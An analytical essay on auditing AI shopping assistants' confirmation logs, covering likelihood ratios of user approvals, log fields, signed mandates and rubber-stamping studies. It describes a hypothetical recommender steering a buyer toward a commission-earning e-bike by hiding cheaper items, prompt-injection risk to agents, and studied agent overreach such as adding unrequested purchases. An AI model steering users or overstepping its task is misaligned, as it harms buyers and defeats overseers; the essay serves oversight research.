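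The answers contradicted the product's description 12% of the time when the system acted on what people said, and 17% of the time when it used the right answers instead of theirs. If people were equally accurate about features the product had and features it lacked, a yes would have a ratio of only about 4 to 6. Wrong answers took an average of 7.1 seconds and right ones 6.6, so response times wouldn't have helped an auditor much in telling them apart.

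Some of these errors may come from the questions, which an algorithm generated by inserting terms from product descriptions into a template. Participants did much better in a similar experiment in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020). The 21 participants answered correctly 95% of the time and were unsure 3.5% of the time, which leaves 1.5% for wrong answers and, on the same assumption, a ratio of about 63. Because results can differ this much between similar tasks, an auditor shouldn't use a ratio measured on someone else's system.

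Search engines that ask a clarifying question often suggest answers to it. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) examines panels that show such a question with two to five suggested answers. Some of the panels that users clicked most had one dominant answer. A click on a suggestion is a little more informative than a yes because the user passed over alternatives, but the search engine chose those alternatives. A user whose goal isn't listed can only pick the nearest answer or ignore the panel.

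People may also check less carefully after answering questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 participants everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as buying a smart lock to install within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before giving a recommendation of about 200 words. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement. One was for a lock that the participant could install personally, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

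| | Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | Accepted a flawed one unchanged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant asked no questions | 61% | 39% | about 1.6 |
| Assistant asked questions first | 76% | 52% | about 1.5 |

The assistant's questions raised acceptance of both good and bad recommendations. Participants who answered them spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and felt that the assistant understood them better. Among those who answered questions, 76% accepted a correct recommendation, 60% accepted one with a flaw in a subject the assistant had asked about, and 43% accepted one with a flaw elsewhere. The acceptance rate for correct recommendations was therefore about 1.3 times the rate for the first kind of flawed recommendation and 1.8 times the rate for the second, so acceptance was weaker evidence that a recommendation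 was right on the subjects the assistant had asked about.

Zheng and colleagues say they can't tell whether this came from participants being asked or from seeing their own preferences reflected in the text. The participants also weren't spending their own money, and might have read more carefully if they had been. Still, the bicycle session is uncomfortably similar. An assistant that asks about the hill, the commute and the preferred colour, then recommends an e-bike to suit all three, may get a yes from someone who has stopped thinking about the £300 limit.

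The ratios of 94 and 1.5 differ so much because RoomLine's callers had to check one detail that they had just spoken aloud, while the smart lock buyers had to compare 200 words with a list of requirements. A yes to "So you're now looking for an e-bike that you can pay for in instalments?" is closer to the telephone case, and a tap on "Confirm" below a long summary is closer to the smart lock case.

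Silence is no more reliable as a sign of agreement in text than on the telephone. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used an AI model to label 100,000 conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the conversations that went wrong. In many of these, the chatbot pursued a different goal from the user's and neither mentioned it. Much of the silence was due to users leaving after a single reply. Among failed conversations in which the user wrote more than once, the figure was 50%, close to the share of wrong implicit confirmations that RoomLine's callers did not correct.

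### The same yes on the origin question

Researchers could count errors in the telephone, product search and smart lock experiments because they had set the goals or requirements themselves. An auditor has no known correct goal to check against when the goal changed during the session. We therefore have to invent some probabilities to see how much we could learn from the yes in the bicycle session about where the new goal came from.

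Suppose that before reading the user's answer, the auditor thinks there is a 60% chance that the user revised the goal and a 40% chance that the recommender shifted it. If the user revised it, the assistant's wording has a 95% chance of fitting what the user now wants. If the recommender shifted it, the chance is 85%, because steering sometimes fails and the assistant proposes an e-bike to someone who still wants a used bicycle. Suppose also that users say yes to 94% of wordings that fit and 6% of wordings that don't, which is close to the Dutch figures, and that these rates don't depend on where the users' goals came from.

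The probability of a yes is then

- if the user revised the goal: 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.896
- if the recommender shifted it: 0.85 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0.06 = 0.808

A recorded yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.896 / 0.808, or about 1.11, on the origin question. The odds that the user revised the goal rise from 1.5 to about 1.66, so the probability rises from 60% to 62.5%. The same yes has a ratio of 0.94 / 0.06, or nearly 16, on the match question. The probability that the wording fits what the user wanted rises from 91% to 99.4%. The auditor can therefore be almost certain that the user wanted an e-bike on credit, but still has little idea whether the user or the recommender changed the goal.

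More careful users would not solve this. Even if every user said yes to every wording that fitted and no to every wording that didn't, the ratio on the origin question would be only 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12. In this model, a yes favours revision only because steering sometimes fails, and a user it failed to persuade would probably have objected. If steering worked just half the time, the ratio would be about 1.8, and a yes would raise the probability of revision to 73%. If it worked 95% of the time, the ratio would be exactly 1. Above that, the ratio would fall slightly below 1, and a yes would be very weak evidence of drift.

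The assumption that a yes depends only on whether the wording fits may overstate how much the log proves. An assistant that steers users might also phrase its questions so that people agree to wordings that don't fit, which would make a yes even weaker evidence.

The ranking of responses is also less useful for deciding whether the user or the recommender changed the goal. A user misled by a doctored list may say unprompted that they want something electric, and mean it. The timing of the statement matters more. If the user typed it before the assistant had shown or mentioned any e-bike, the assistant's praise of e-bikes can't have caused it, although an earlier advertisement might have.

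### Ten approvals from one session

Multiplying together a ratio of 1.11 for each yes in a session would be a mistake, because it assumes that the answers are independent under each hypothesis. If the assistant asked its question ten times and the user said yes each time, an auditor who did this would get about 2.8 and wrongly conclude that there is an 81% chance that the user revised the goal.

The correct calculation takes each answer in the light of the earlier ones:

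P(Y₁, Y₂, …, Y₁₀ | H) = P(Y₁ | H) × P(Y₂ | Y₁, H) × … × P(Y₁₀ | Y₁, …, Y₉, H)

Here Y₁ is the first yes, Y₂ the second, and so on. Once someone has said they want an e-bike, they will probably say so again a minute later, whether they or the assistant changed the goal. The later terms are therefore nearly the same under both hypotheses and almost cancel out.

In the invented example, if what the user wants stays the same throughout, all ten answers depend on whether that one wording fits it. Ten yeses would make it practically certain that the wording fits. The ratio on the origin question would then be 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, compared with 1.11 for a single yes. The nine additional yeses would raise the probability that the user revised the goal from 62.45% to 62.64%.

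Repeated approvals can mislead an auditor on the match question too. Zou and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers varied from person to person, and that a few questions almost always got wrong answers. Someone who misunderstands a question once may misunderstand it the same way again. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that one user in twenty says yes to every confirmation. A user whose goal the wording doesn't fit then has at least a 5% chance of giving an unbroken run of yeses of any length, so the ratio for such a run can't exceed 1 / 0.05, or 20. An auditor who treated ten yeses as independent, each with a ratio of 16, would multiply them and get about a trillion.

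When a user approves ten different wordings, each yes could be excellent evidence that the user accepted that step, but it would not show whether the user or the assistant had chosen the direction. For example, a user might agree to raise the limit to £400, then to look at new bicycles, then to consider paying monthly, and so on until the price reaches £1,400. The answers would also not be independent, because each step started from the one before.

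A later approval adds more evidence if the user has since learned something that would lead a steered user to answer differently, such as that £280 bicycles were hidden and that the assistant earns more on e-bikes. If 80% of users who revised the goal themselves would still say yes, but only 40% of users the recommender steered would, the second yes would have a likelihood ratio of 2. It would raise the probability that the user revised the goal from 62.5% to about 77%, far more than nine repetitions of the original question could. The 80% and 40% are guesses, though, and an auditor would need to find out how steered users actually respond to such a disclosure before relying on them.

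## What a log must record and who must write it

The yes in the bicycle session is weak evidence of who changed the goal, so an auditor has to rely on the rest of the entry. A useful entry has a field for each question the auditor would otherwise have to answer by guessing. But the company that runs the recommender usually fills in those fields, and it is the party under audit.

### What each field is for

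An auditor needs both goals in full to establish what changed. In the bicycle session, the user first asked for a used bicycle costing less than £300. Both conditions later disappeared, and the assistant's question mentioned neither. The user agreed to a motor and monthly payments, and may have assumed that the £300 limit no longer applied, but the assistant never asked. Comparing the two goals condition by condition would reveal the missing conditions. The log should also store the working goal the system used to search, since the assistant may have stopped applying the limit ten minutes before it asked the user anything.

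For each new condition, the log should record where it first appeared, such as a message, a search result, an advertisement or a suggested reply. The word "electric" is stronger evidence that the user changed the goal if the user typed it before seeing any e-bikes.

The log must record the prompt exactly as the user saw it, including the options, their order and any default, because all of these can influence the answer. It must also record how much effort each answer required. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-61/19* (2020) concerned paper contracts with the mobile operator Orange România. Customers who didn't want the company to keep a copy of their identity document had to say so in a separate written declaration, and the court held that this extra step was liable to restrict their freedom to refuse. A shopping assistant creates a small version of the same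 problem when "Yes" is a button and "No" means typing out a new request.

The largest field is the record of what the user saw before the prompt. It should include the items in order, with their prices, descriptions and sponsorship labels, and everything the assistant wrote about them. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the assistant's text mattered far more than the order of the items.

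Even this record can't show what the assistant left out. To catch the hidden £280 bicycles, the system would have to save the items that met the user's last stated goal at that moment, whether or not it displayed them. Saving the whole catalogue would be excessive, but the fifty best matches for a used commuter bicycle under £300 would take very little space.

The log should record what each price included. A £280 bicycle goes over the limit once £35 delivery is added, so an assistant might have an honest reason to leave it out. In *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), automated tools could determine the full cost of an order at only 18 of 330 online merchants.

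Response times are easy to store but hard to interpret, as the product search experiment by Zou and colleagues showed. Extreme values are more useful, because nobody reads a 200-word summary in three seconds. Edits are better evidence than response times. A user who changes "an e-bike that you can pay for in instalments" to "an e-bike under £900" has clearly read the sentence and set a new limit in their own words.

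The log must keep refusals, ignored prompts and reversals as well as approvals, since an assistant that keeps asking will eventually collect some mistaken yeses. Suppose that a user says yes to 94% of wordings that fit their goal and 6% of wordings that don't, as in the earlier invented example. Suppose also that the assistant asks the same question up to six times and stops at the first yes. If the answers were independent, a user whose goal the wording didn't fit would say yes at some point with probability

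1 − 0.94⁶ ≈ 0.31

A user whose goal did match would almost certainly say yes. If the log kept only the yes, its likelihood ratio on the match question would be about 1 / 0.31, or 3.2, but an auditor who took it for the answer to a single question would use nearly 16. Real answers aren't independent, since someone who has refused five times may be firm or getting tired, but an auditor can't consider either possibility without knowing about the refusals.

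Companies change these systems often, so each entry should identify the version of the model, its instructions and its ranking target. Otherwise an auditor might clear last month's assistant based on a test of this month's. The entry should also include the probability that the system would ask for confirmation at that moment, because some statistical tests of the system's influence require it and nobody could reliably calculate it a year later.

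The last field records what the system did next. If the user said no and the system kept showing e-bikes, the refusal had no effect. If the user said yes to "show me a few e-bikes" and the system then removed every used bicycle, it treated a small approval as a much larger one.

### Two entries for the bicycle session

A poor entry might consist of a single line.

| Time | Confirmed goal | Answer |
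|---|---|---|
| 18:40 | E-bike, instalments | Yes |

Everything in it is true, but an auditor who read it would not know that the session began with a £300 limit, or even that the goal had changed.

A good entry for the same moment might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal before | User typed at 18:20: used commuter bicycle, under £300 |
| Goal after | Assistant proposed at 18:40: e-bike, payable in instalments |
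| Changes | Added: electric, instalments. Dropped without mention: used, under £300 |
| First appearances | E-bikes: assistant's results, 18:22. Instalments: assistant's message, 18:29. User first mentioned e-bikes at 18:31 |
| Prompt | "So you're now looking for an e-bike that you can pay for in instalments?" Buttons: "Yes" (first, highlighted), "Not now". Returning to the old goal meant typing it again |
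| Shown before the prompt | 20 e-bikes and 2 used bicycles, with order, prices and descriptions; full text of the assistant's messages |
| Met the old goal but not shown | 6 used bicycles, 3 of them at £280 including delivery |
| Response | "Yes" after 2.4 seconds, no edits |
| Earlier prompts | 18:33, "Shall I show only e-bikes?": no answer. 18:36, same question: "Not now" |
| System | Version 8.3; ranking target: expected commission; probability of asking: 0.7 |
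| Next actions | Assistant removed used bicycles from the results at 18:40. User paid £1,400 at 18:52 |

This entry suggests recommender drift, because the assistant introduced both e-bikes and credit and left out six bicycles that met the request. Goal revision would be much more likely if the same fields showed that the results had omitted no suitable bicycle and that the user had asked about something electric for a steep hill before any e-bike appeared.

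Even the good entry can't show whether the user would have bought a £280 bicycle after seeing one, or whether a colleague had recommended an e-bike at lunch.

### Existing kinds of record

Companies in Europe already have to keep a related kind of record. Article 7(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company that relies on consent to process personal data to be able to show that the person gave it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, states in its short guide *Consent under GDPR* (2026) that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Silence, inactivity, pre-ticked boxes and scrolling through a page don't count.

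These rules concern personal data, so they don't normally cover a shopper's approval of an e-bike, but their burden of proof is worth adopting. The company benefits from the person's consent and controls the evidence, so it has to prove that the consent was valid. Pointing to a correctly configured website isn't enough. The company could keep details of the session, a description of the consent procedure at the time and a copy of what the person saw. On the same principle, an auditor could count missing log fields against a shopping assistant's operator, as long as the operator knew in advance which fields to keep.

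ISO/IEC TS 27560, an international technical specification, gives consent records a common structure. *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV* (Pandit, Krog and Lindquist, 2024) describes its four parts, which cover the record itself, the data processing, the parties, and events such as giving or withdrawing consent. Mandatory fields include the purpose, the privacy notice, the language, the time of each event and the method of withdrawal. Each change can become a new event with its own time, so a withdrawal needn't overwrite the earlier consent, and confirmation logs should record changes the same way.

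The specification, ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies* (2023), has no field for who first suggested the purpose, presumably because a company asking for data always suggests it. It also has no fields for what the person looked at before the notice or how long they took to answer. Pandit and colleagues report that it treats who maintains the record as an "implementation detail", but for an auditor, who maintains a log may be the most important fact about it. The specification was under revision in July 2026.

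The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is closer to the bicycle session, because it records what people authorise AI shopping agents to buy or do. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. Its digitally signed records are called mandates. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a Checkout Mandate covers the goods and a Payment Mandate covers the money.

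Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions before anyone has settled on a purchase, such as a maximum price or a list of acceptable products and sellers. A closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly. If the user has left, the agent signs them, and the merchant and the payment companies check them against the open mandates that the user approved earlier. Descriptions from 2025, and de Valois-Franklin and colleagues in 2026, use the older names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate, which roughly correspond to open and closed Checkout Mandates.

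Users approve mandates on a trusted surface, a screen that all the parties rely on to display the terms and obtain consent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires conventional software, not a language model, to run this screen. This should stop a chatbot from making up the final wording, but the shopping agent still writes the terms after working out what the user wants. The specification leaves how it does this out of scope.

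An open mandate signed before shopping could be very useful to an auditor because it would preserve the user's opening goal. If the bicycle user had approved one with a £300 maximum, the £1,400 e-bike would have failed the check. The user would then have had to approve the purchase directly or sign a new open mandate, and either would have left signed evidence of both goals. But a user who stays for the whole session, as ours did, doesn't need an open mandate. Without one, the only mandates would be the closed ones for the e-bike. If the user refused the purchase, there would be no mandate at all, because the trusted surface creates one only after the user agrees.

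AP2's designers assume that any agent might turn against its user, for example after reading malicious instructions hidden in a web page. They rely on the user's signed limits to cap the damage if an agent picks bad products. A £300 limit would do that, but if the assistant had first persuaded the user to accept £1,400, the signed limit would be £1,400.

| What an auditor needs | GDPR Article 7(1) | ISO/IEC TS 27560 | AP2 |
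|---|---|---|---|
| The terms the person approved | Yes | Yes, with the notice | Yes |
| The earlier goal | No | Earlier consent events only | Only in an earlier open mandate |
| Who first proposed the change | No | No | No |
| What the person saw beforehand | Information given with the request | The notice | The final terms |
| Who keeps the record | The company | Left open | Several parties can hold copies |

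### What a signature proves

To sign a text digitally, software first computes a hash of it, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. The software then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly this text, so an auditor can rule out later changes by anyone without the key.

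It can't show why the user agreed. Suppose that the software signs every approval. Then

P(signature | yes, user revised the goal) = P(signature | yes, system shifted the goal) = 1

and the signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 on the origin question. The same is true of the match question, because the software signs a mistaken yes as readily as a considered one. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues make this point about agent payment protocols, whose signatures are strong evidence of the facts they cover but "do not show that the signed cart matched the person's request".

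Orange România's customer contracts had the same weakness. They contained a ticked box indicating that the customer agreed to the company keeping a copy of their identity document, but the company had ticked it before the customer signed. The CJEU held that such a contract can't demonstrate valid consent, although nobody suggested that the signatures were forged.

An auditor should also find out whose key made the signature. Under AP2, the user can hold a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank, and approve the mandate through a wallet or similar app. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can display the terms, collect the user's answer and sign with its own key. The second kind of signature proves that the company recorded a yes, which is hardly stronger evidence than the company's own word when the company is under audit.

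The words on the screen may also differ from the signed terms. In AP2's example of a request for approval, the text for the confirmation screen and the terms of the mandate are separate pieces of data, and both give the price as $150. A log should keep both, because an auditor should check that they match in real records.

### When the stored answer is false

Cookie banners show that a record can be wrong from the moment it is made. Many European websites use an advertising industry standard called the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) to encode visitors' choices as a string of characters. According to *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026), this string is stored in a cookie on the visitor's own device, but the banner's software writes it. In 2020, Matte, Bielova and Santos reported that some websites had stored consent before visitors made a choice, or after they refused.

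Such faults have continued. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) notes that the GDPR has reduced third-party tracking on individual websites, but violations persist. The newest large measurement comes from California, where the law lets companies sell personal data until the user opts out. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 popular websites in late 2025, first without opting out and then with several opt-out methods. They found that 82.7% of the advertisers never received either of the two standard records of a visitor's choice. Each method only slightly reduced the amount of advertising material the websites loaded.

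Some websites record a person's choice incorrectly even when the person has stated it plainly. Aziz and Wilson cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which 17% of publishers failed to correctly process opt-outs made through a banner, and several studies in which about half of publishers failed to record an opt-out that the visitor's browser had sent automatically.

None of this shows how often shopping assistants store false approvals. A visitor's choice about tracking may pass through a website, a consent company and dozens of advertisers, while an assistant's operator can record an answer directly from its own chat. Many of the errors may also be bugs. But the incentive is similar, because the company recording the answer stands to make money from a yes, whether to tracking or to a £1,400 e-bike.

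Aziz and Wilson could detect problems because they had made the choices themselves and knew what the records should contain. An auditor could do the same with test accounts by saying no at agreed moments and then checking the log for each refusal.

### Dividing the work

An operator under audit shouldn't control every stage of the record, but an auditor can't exclude the operator, because only the operator knows everything that its system considered, displayed and left out. A workable arrangement would divide the tasks as follows.

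1. The assistant proposes a new wording of the goal.
2. A screen outside the operator's control shows this wording beside the user's opening request, and points out any condition that has disappeared. The user can accept the new goal, edit it or keep the old one with equal effort.
3. The user's device signs the text it displayed and the user's answer, with a key that the operator can't use. It gives the user a copy and sends a hash to an independent record keeper.
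4. The operator adds what it had shown, what it had left out, the system version and the other technical fields. It signs these in its own name and immediately sends their hash to the same record keeper.

In the bicycle session, the second step might produce a screen that read: "You asked for a used bicycle under £300. The assistant suggests an e-bike, with monthly payments and no price limit." This would delay a user who wanted the e-bike because of the hill by a few seconds, but it would give a user who had forgotten about the limit a chance to reconsider.

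The operator's signature proves nothing about the user, but it prevents the operator from later denying that it supplied a particular list of bicycles. The operator also has to commit to that list before it knows whether anyone will complain.

To make tampering evident, each entry can include the hash of the one before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, H is the hash function, and hₙ is the new hash. If the operator rewrote the third of ten entries, the third hash and every later one would change. The operator could recompute them all, so the chain protects the log only if somebody else already holds a copy of the tenth hash.

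A chain of hashes can't stop an operator from writing a false entry or leaving out a refusal, so the auditor needs records from other people. The user's copy might contain a "Not now" that the operator's log lacks, and a separate merchant's stock records might show three bicycles at £280. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a case without such records, in which an agent tries to book a resort whose website gives the nightly rate but doesn't mention tax. If the final charge exceeds the user's budget, the agent has the only record of the terms displayed. They therefore distinguish between the evidence available before payment and what would be available with signed offers from merchants, independent witnesses and payment processors' records.

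AP2 could support much of this division, because a browser, a phone's operating system or a separate wallet can provide the trusted surface. But it also lets a single company play every role, so compliance with the protocol doesn't show that anyone independent was involved. A separate screen might still belong to a company that sells advertising or has its own shopping assistant. Even if that company is honest, the screen can't show bicycles that the operator never sent to it.

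An independent screen would also interrupt people, so an operator could reasonably reserve it for large changes, such as a higher price limit or a switch to credit, and record smaller changes in the chat.

### The cost to privacy

The good entry for the bicycle session also shows that the user may have had trouble paying £1,400 at once, put off a decision twice and then agreed in 2.4 seconds. From such entries across thousands of customers, the operator could learn which people give in at the third prompt, and so use a log intended to expose steering to steer people more effectively. The operator should therefore keep the log separate from the data it uses to train and personalise the assistant.

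A confirmation log could also collect less data. Under the GDPR, the duty to demonstrate consent doesn't justify collecting more than the proof requires, and the log could follow the same rule. The system could write a full entry only when the goal changes, refer to products by number if a dated copy of the catalogue exists, and delete entries once the period for complaints has passed. An auditor or regulator should approve these rules in advance, because an operator that set its own might leave out evidence against itself, such as the list of bicycles it hadn't shown.

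Keeping full entries for only a random sample of changes would reduce the amount of data much further. If users change their goals a million times a month and the system keeps full entries for 1% of the changes, the auditor would have 10,000 entries. If the assistant had left out suitable items before 5% of the changes, the estimate from the sample would usually be within about 0.4 percentage points of the truth. That is precise enough to judge the assistant as a whole. But our bicycle user would have a 99% chance of having no full entry to support a complaint.

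Sealing lets the operator keep details that hardly anyone can read. The operator could encrypt each entry so that only an independent body could unlock it, after a complaint or for an audit. Pandit and colleagues report that ISO/IEC TS 27560 recommends leaving sensitive information out of consent records, or using masking or pseudonyms if it must be included. They add that this has to be balanced against telling people what they agreed to.

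AP2 uses a finer method called selective disclosure. A mandate can contain hashes in place of individual details, and the agent reveals only the details each recipient needs. For example, a merchant can confirm that it is on the user's list of acceptable sellers without learning who else is on it. The software mixes a random value into each detail before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could discover a hidden price limit by hashing every whole number of pounds up to 10,000 and looking for a match.

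Selective disclosure lets the party presenting a record choose what to reveal. This suits a merchant better than an auditor, because in an audit that party might be the operator. The auditor should choose the sessions and see every field in them, while merchants and advertisers should see as little as possible.

Another option is to keep the full log on the user's device and leave the operator with only the hashes. In a dispute, the user could hand over the entries and the auditor could check them against the hashes, without the operator holding a central store of everyone's hesitations. But the log can be lost when people lose their phones or delete the app, and a user whom the assistant has steered successfully may see no reason to complain.

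## Consent fatigue and rubber-stamping

An independent screen and a complete log help little if the user approves whatever appears. In the good entry for the bicycle session, the user said yes 2.4 seconds after the third prompt in seven minutes. They may have already known their answer or wanted the questions to stop.

Consent fatigue is the decline in attention that repeated requests for approval cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" and describes users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Rubber-stamping means approving something without judging it. Fatigue is one cause, but people who are in a hurry can also rubber-stamp, even at the first prompt of the day.

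A user who understands a question but doesn't care about the answer can look the same from outside as one who rubber-stamps it. For example, the assistant might ask, "Shall I include bicycles without mudguards?" The user knows what mudguards do, doesn't care about them, and sensibly taps "Yes" at once. The assistant has valid permission to widen the search, but the yes is no evidence that the user prefers a bicycle without mudguards. This user differs from one who rubber-stamps in how they would react to learning exactly what they had approved. The indifferent user wouldn't mind, while a user who had removed a £300 limit without thinking might be furious.

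All of these can produce the same record. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment involving smart locks and other everyday decisions, participants left roughly 220 of 360 faulty paragraphs unchanged. The researchers then explained each planted fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it.

About 105 of them came from people who said they had noticed nothing, 76 from people who had suspected a problem, and 39 from people who said they had seen the fault and kept the paragraph anyway. Some of those 39 may not have minded waiting two weeks for a lock. The split is rough because people's memories of what they noticed are unreliable once someone has pointed out the answer. But each participant saw only three recommendations, which is hardly enough to tire anyone.

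### Why people stop reading

Each time a prompt turns out to be harmless, the user learns that reading it was a waste of time. If "Yes" lets the session continue and "No" leads to more questions, approving is also faster. The habit of approving without reading can carry over from one product to another. Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to Accept?* (2010), a field experiment with more than 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, found that people accepted a consent dialog more readily when it resembled a software licence agreement. Cookie banners have presumably strengthened the habit since then.

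Visible consequences can interrupt rubber-stamping. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that users became significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. A shopper whose assistant steered them to an e-bike may never get that warning, because the e-bike works well and they never see the good £280 bicycles.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest test of attention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse a coding agent's commands, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

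Fatigue could explain that fall, but so could differences between the testers, since each faced only one dangerous command. Those who had already got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with an automated check. Either way, fatigue can explain only a small part of the rubber-stamping if 83% of testers approved a dangerous command near the beginning.

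Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use. That rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were fine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching whether users disagree with an agent less often over time. But disagreement would also fall if the agent got better at its job. To distinguish improvement from rubber-stamping, an auditor would need something like catch questions, which are deliberately wrong restatements.

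### A simulated day with an assistant

The most useful experiment for shopping is in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the tasks. They included adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

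One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had already decided which actions could run automatically and which needed the user's approval. The last group set its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when prompted | Overreaching actions that ran |
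|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action (34 people) | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Automated review (44 people) | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Wrote own rules (35 people) | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The 35 users who wrote their own rules mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of them chose it for all four categories. Their rules blocked 31 overreaching actions outright and let 15 run automatically. The users were prompted about the remaining 199 and approved 133. So 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group had a user's approval on record.

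In the group asked to approve each action, users approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones. An approval therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favour of the action being part of the task. A refusal was much stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 10 in favour of overreach, because users refused 59.7% of overreaching actions but only 5.9% of necessary ones. This is another reason to keep refusals in the log.

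The ratio for a yes was lower in the other groups. With automated review, users had to decide on only three necessary actions, and the completion rate implies they approved about 89% of those, which gives a ratio of about 1.9. In the group that wrote its own rules, the ratio can't have exceeded 1.5, even if users approved every necessary action they saw, because they also approved 66.8% of the overreaching ones.

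Fatigue probably doesn't explain all this, because the group with the most prompts approved the least overreach. The people who wrote rules didn't rush either, spending about 9 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 8 in the group that had to approve everything. Selection may explain part of the difference in approved overreach, since a "never" rule removed exactly the actions that its author would have refused. It can't explain all of it, because 60.4% of overreaching actions ran even after counting those automatic blocks. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risks, but Yan's data can't show whether this happened.

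The experiment has other limits. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, although the gap was just as large among participants recruited earlier. Participants weren't risking their own money or messages, and 18 prompts may be too few to show what happens after a hundred.

### An approval that fits two stories

Some users probably wanted the extra actions, in which case their approvals weren't rubber stamps. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, 88% of the group that had to approve each action said yes, as did everyone who saw that prompt in the group that wrote rules. Most people would regard the call as a helpful extension of the task. Excluding it raises the first group's likelihood ratio from 2.3 to 2.9.

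Approval of travel insurance is harder to interpret. One user may approve it after deciding that $12 is a fair price for peace of mind, and another may approve it just to get past the prompt. Yan had also asked participants beforehand how they would want the assistant to handle such actions. In 56 cases, a participant who wrote rules had said "never" to an overreaching action and later saw a prompt for it. In 24 of those cases, the participant approved it. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or they may have stopped paying attention, but the log would record the same approval either way.

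A simple model shows how badly the approval rate alone separates these explanations. Let r be the share of prompts that users approve without reading. When they do read, suppose that they say yes to 94% of proposals they want and 6% of proposals they don't, as in the earlier invented example. Then

P(yes | wanted) = r + (1 − r) × 0.94

P(yes | not wanted) = r + (1 − r) × 0.06

If users wanted none of the overreaching actions, an approval rate of 40.3% would mean they approved about 36% of prompts without reading them. If they read every prompt, the same rate would mean they wanted about 39% of the overreaching actions. Any mixture in between would also fit. To tell which explanation is right, an auditor would need to know what each user wanted or whether they read the prompt.

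The same formulas show what rubber-stamping does to a confirmation log.

| Prompts approved without reading | Likelihood ratio of a yes on the match question |
|---|---|
| None | about 16 |
| 10% | about 6 |
| 30% | about 2.8 |
| 50% | about 1.8 |

Rubber-stamping mostly weakens the log as evidence on the match question. In the earlier example, if users approve 30% of prompts without reading them, the ratio on the origin question falls only from 1.11 to 1.07, because it was already close to 1. An auditor can usually at least trust a log about what the user wanted, but may not be able to when users are tired.

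### What experienced users do

Programmers who work with AI agents get a lot of practice at approving requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "after that, I stopped caring". Another described almost abandoning review with three hours left before a deadline.

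Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. This is closer to a judgment that the risk was low than to rubber-stamping. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked requests more carefully when the agent wanted to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so carelessness is probably more common than they reported.

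Salerno and colleagues warn that a series of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, and that software shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. For example, if a user has approved three suggestions to raise the price limit, a shopping assistant might easily conclude that they don't care much about price and stop asking. The log would then contain three approvals followed by a decision the user never made.

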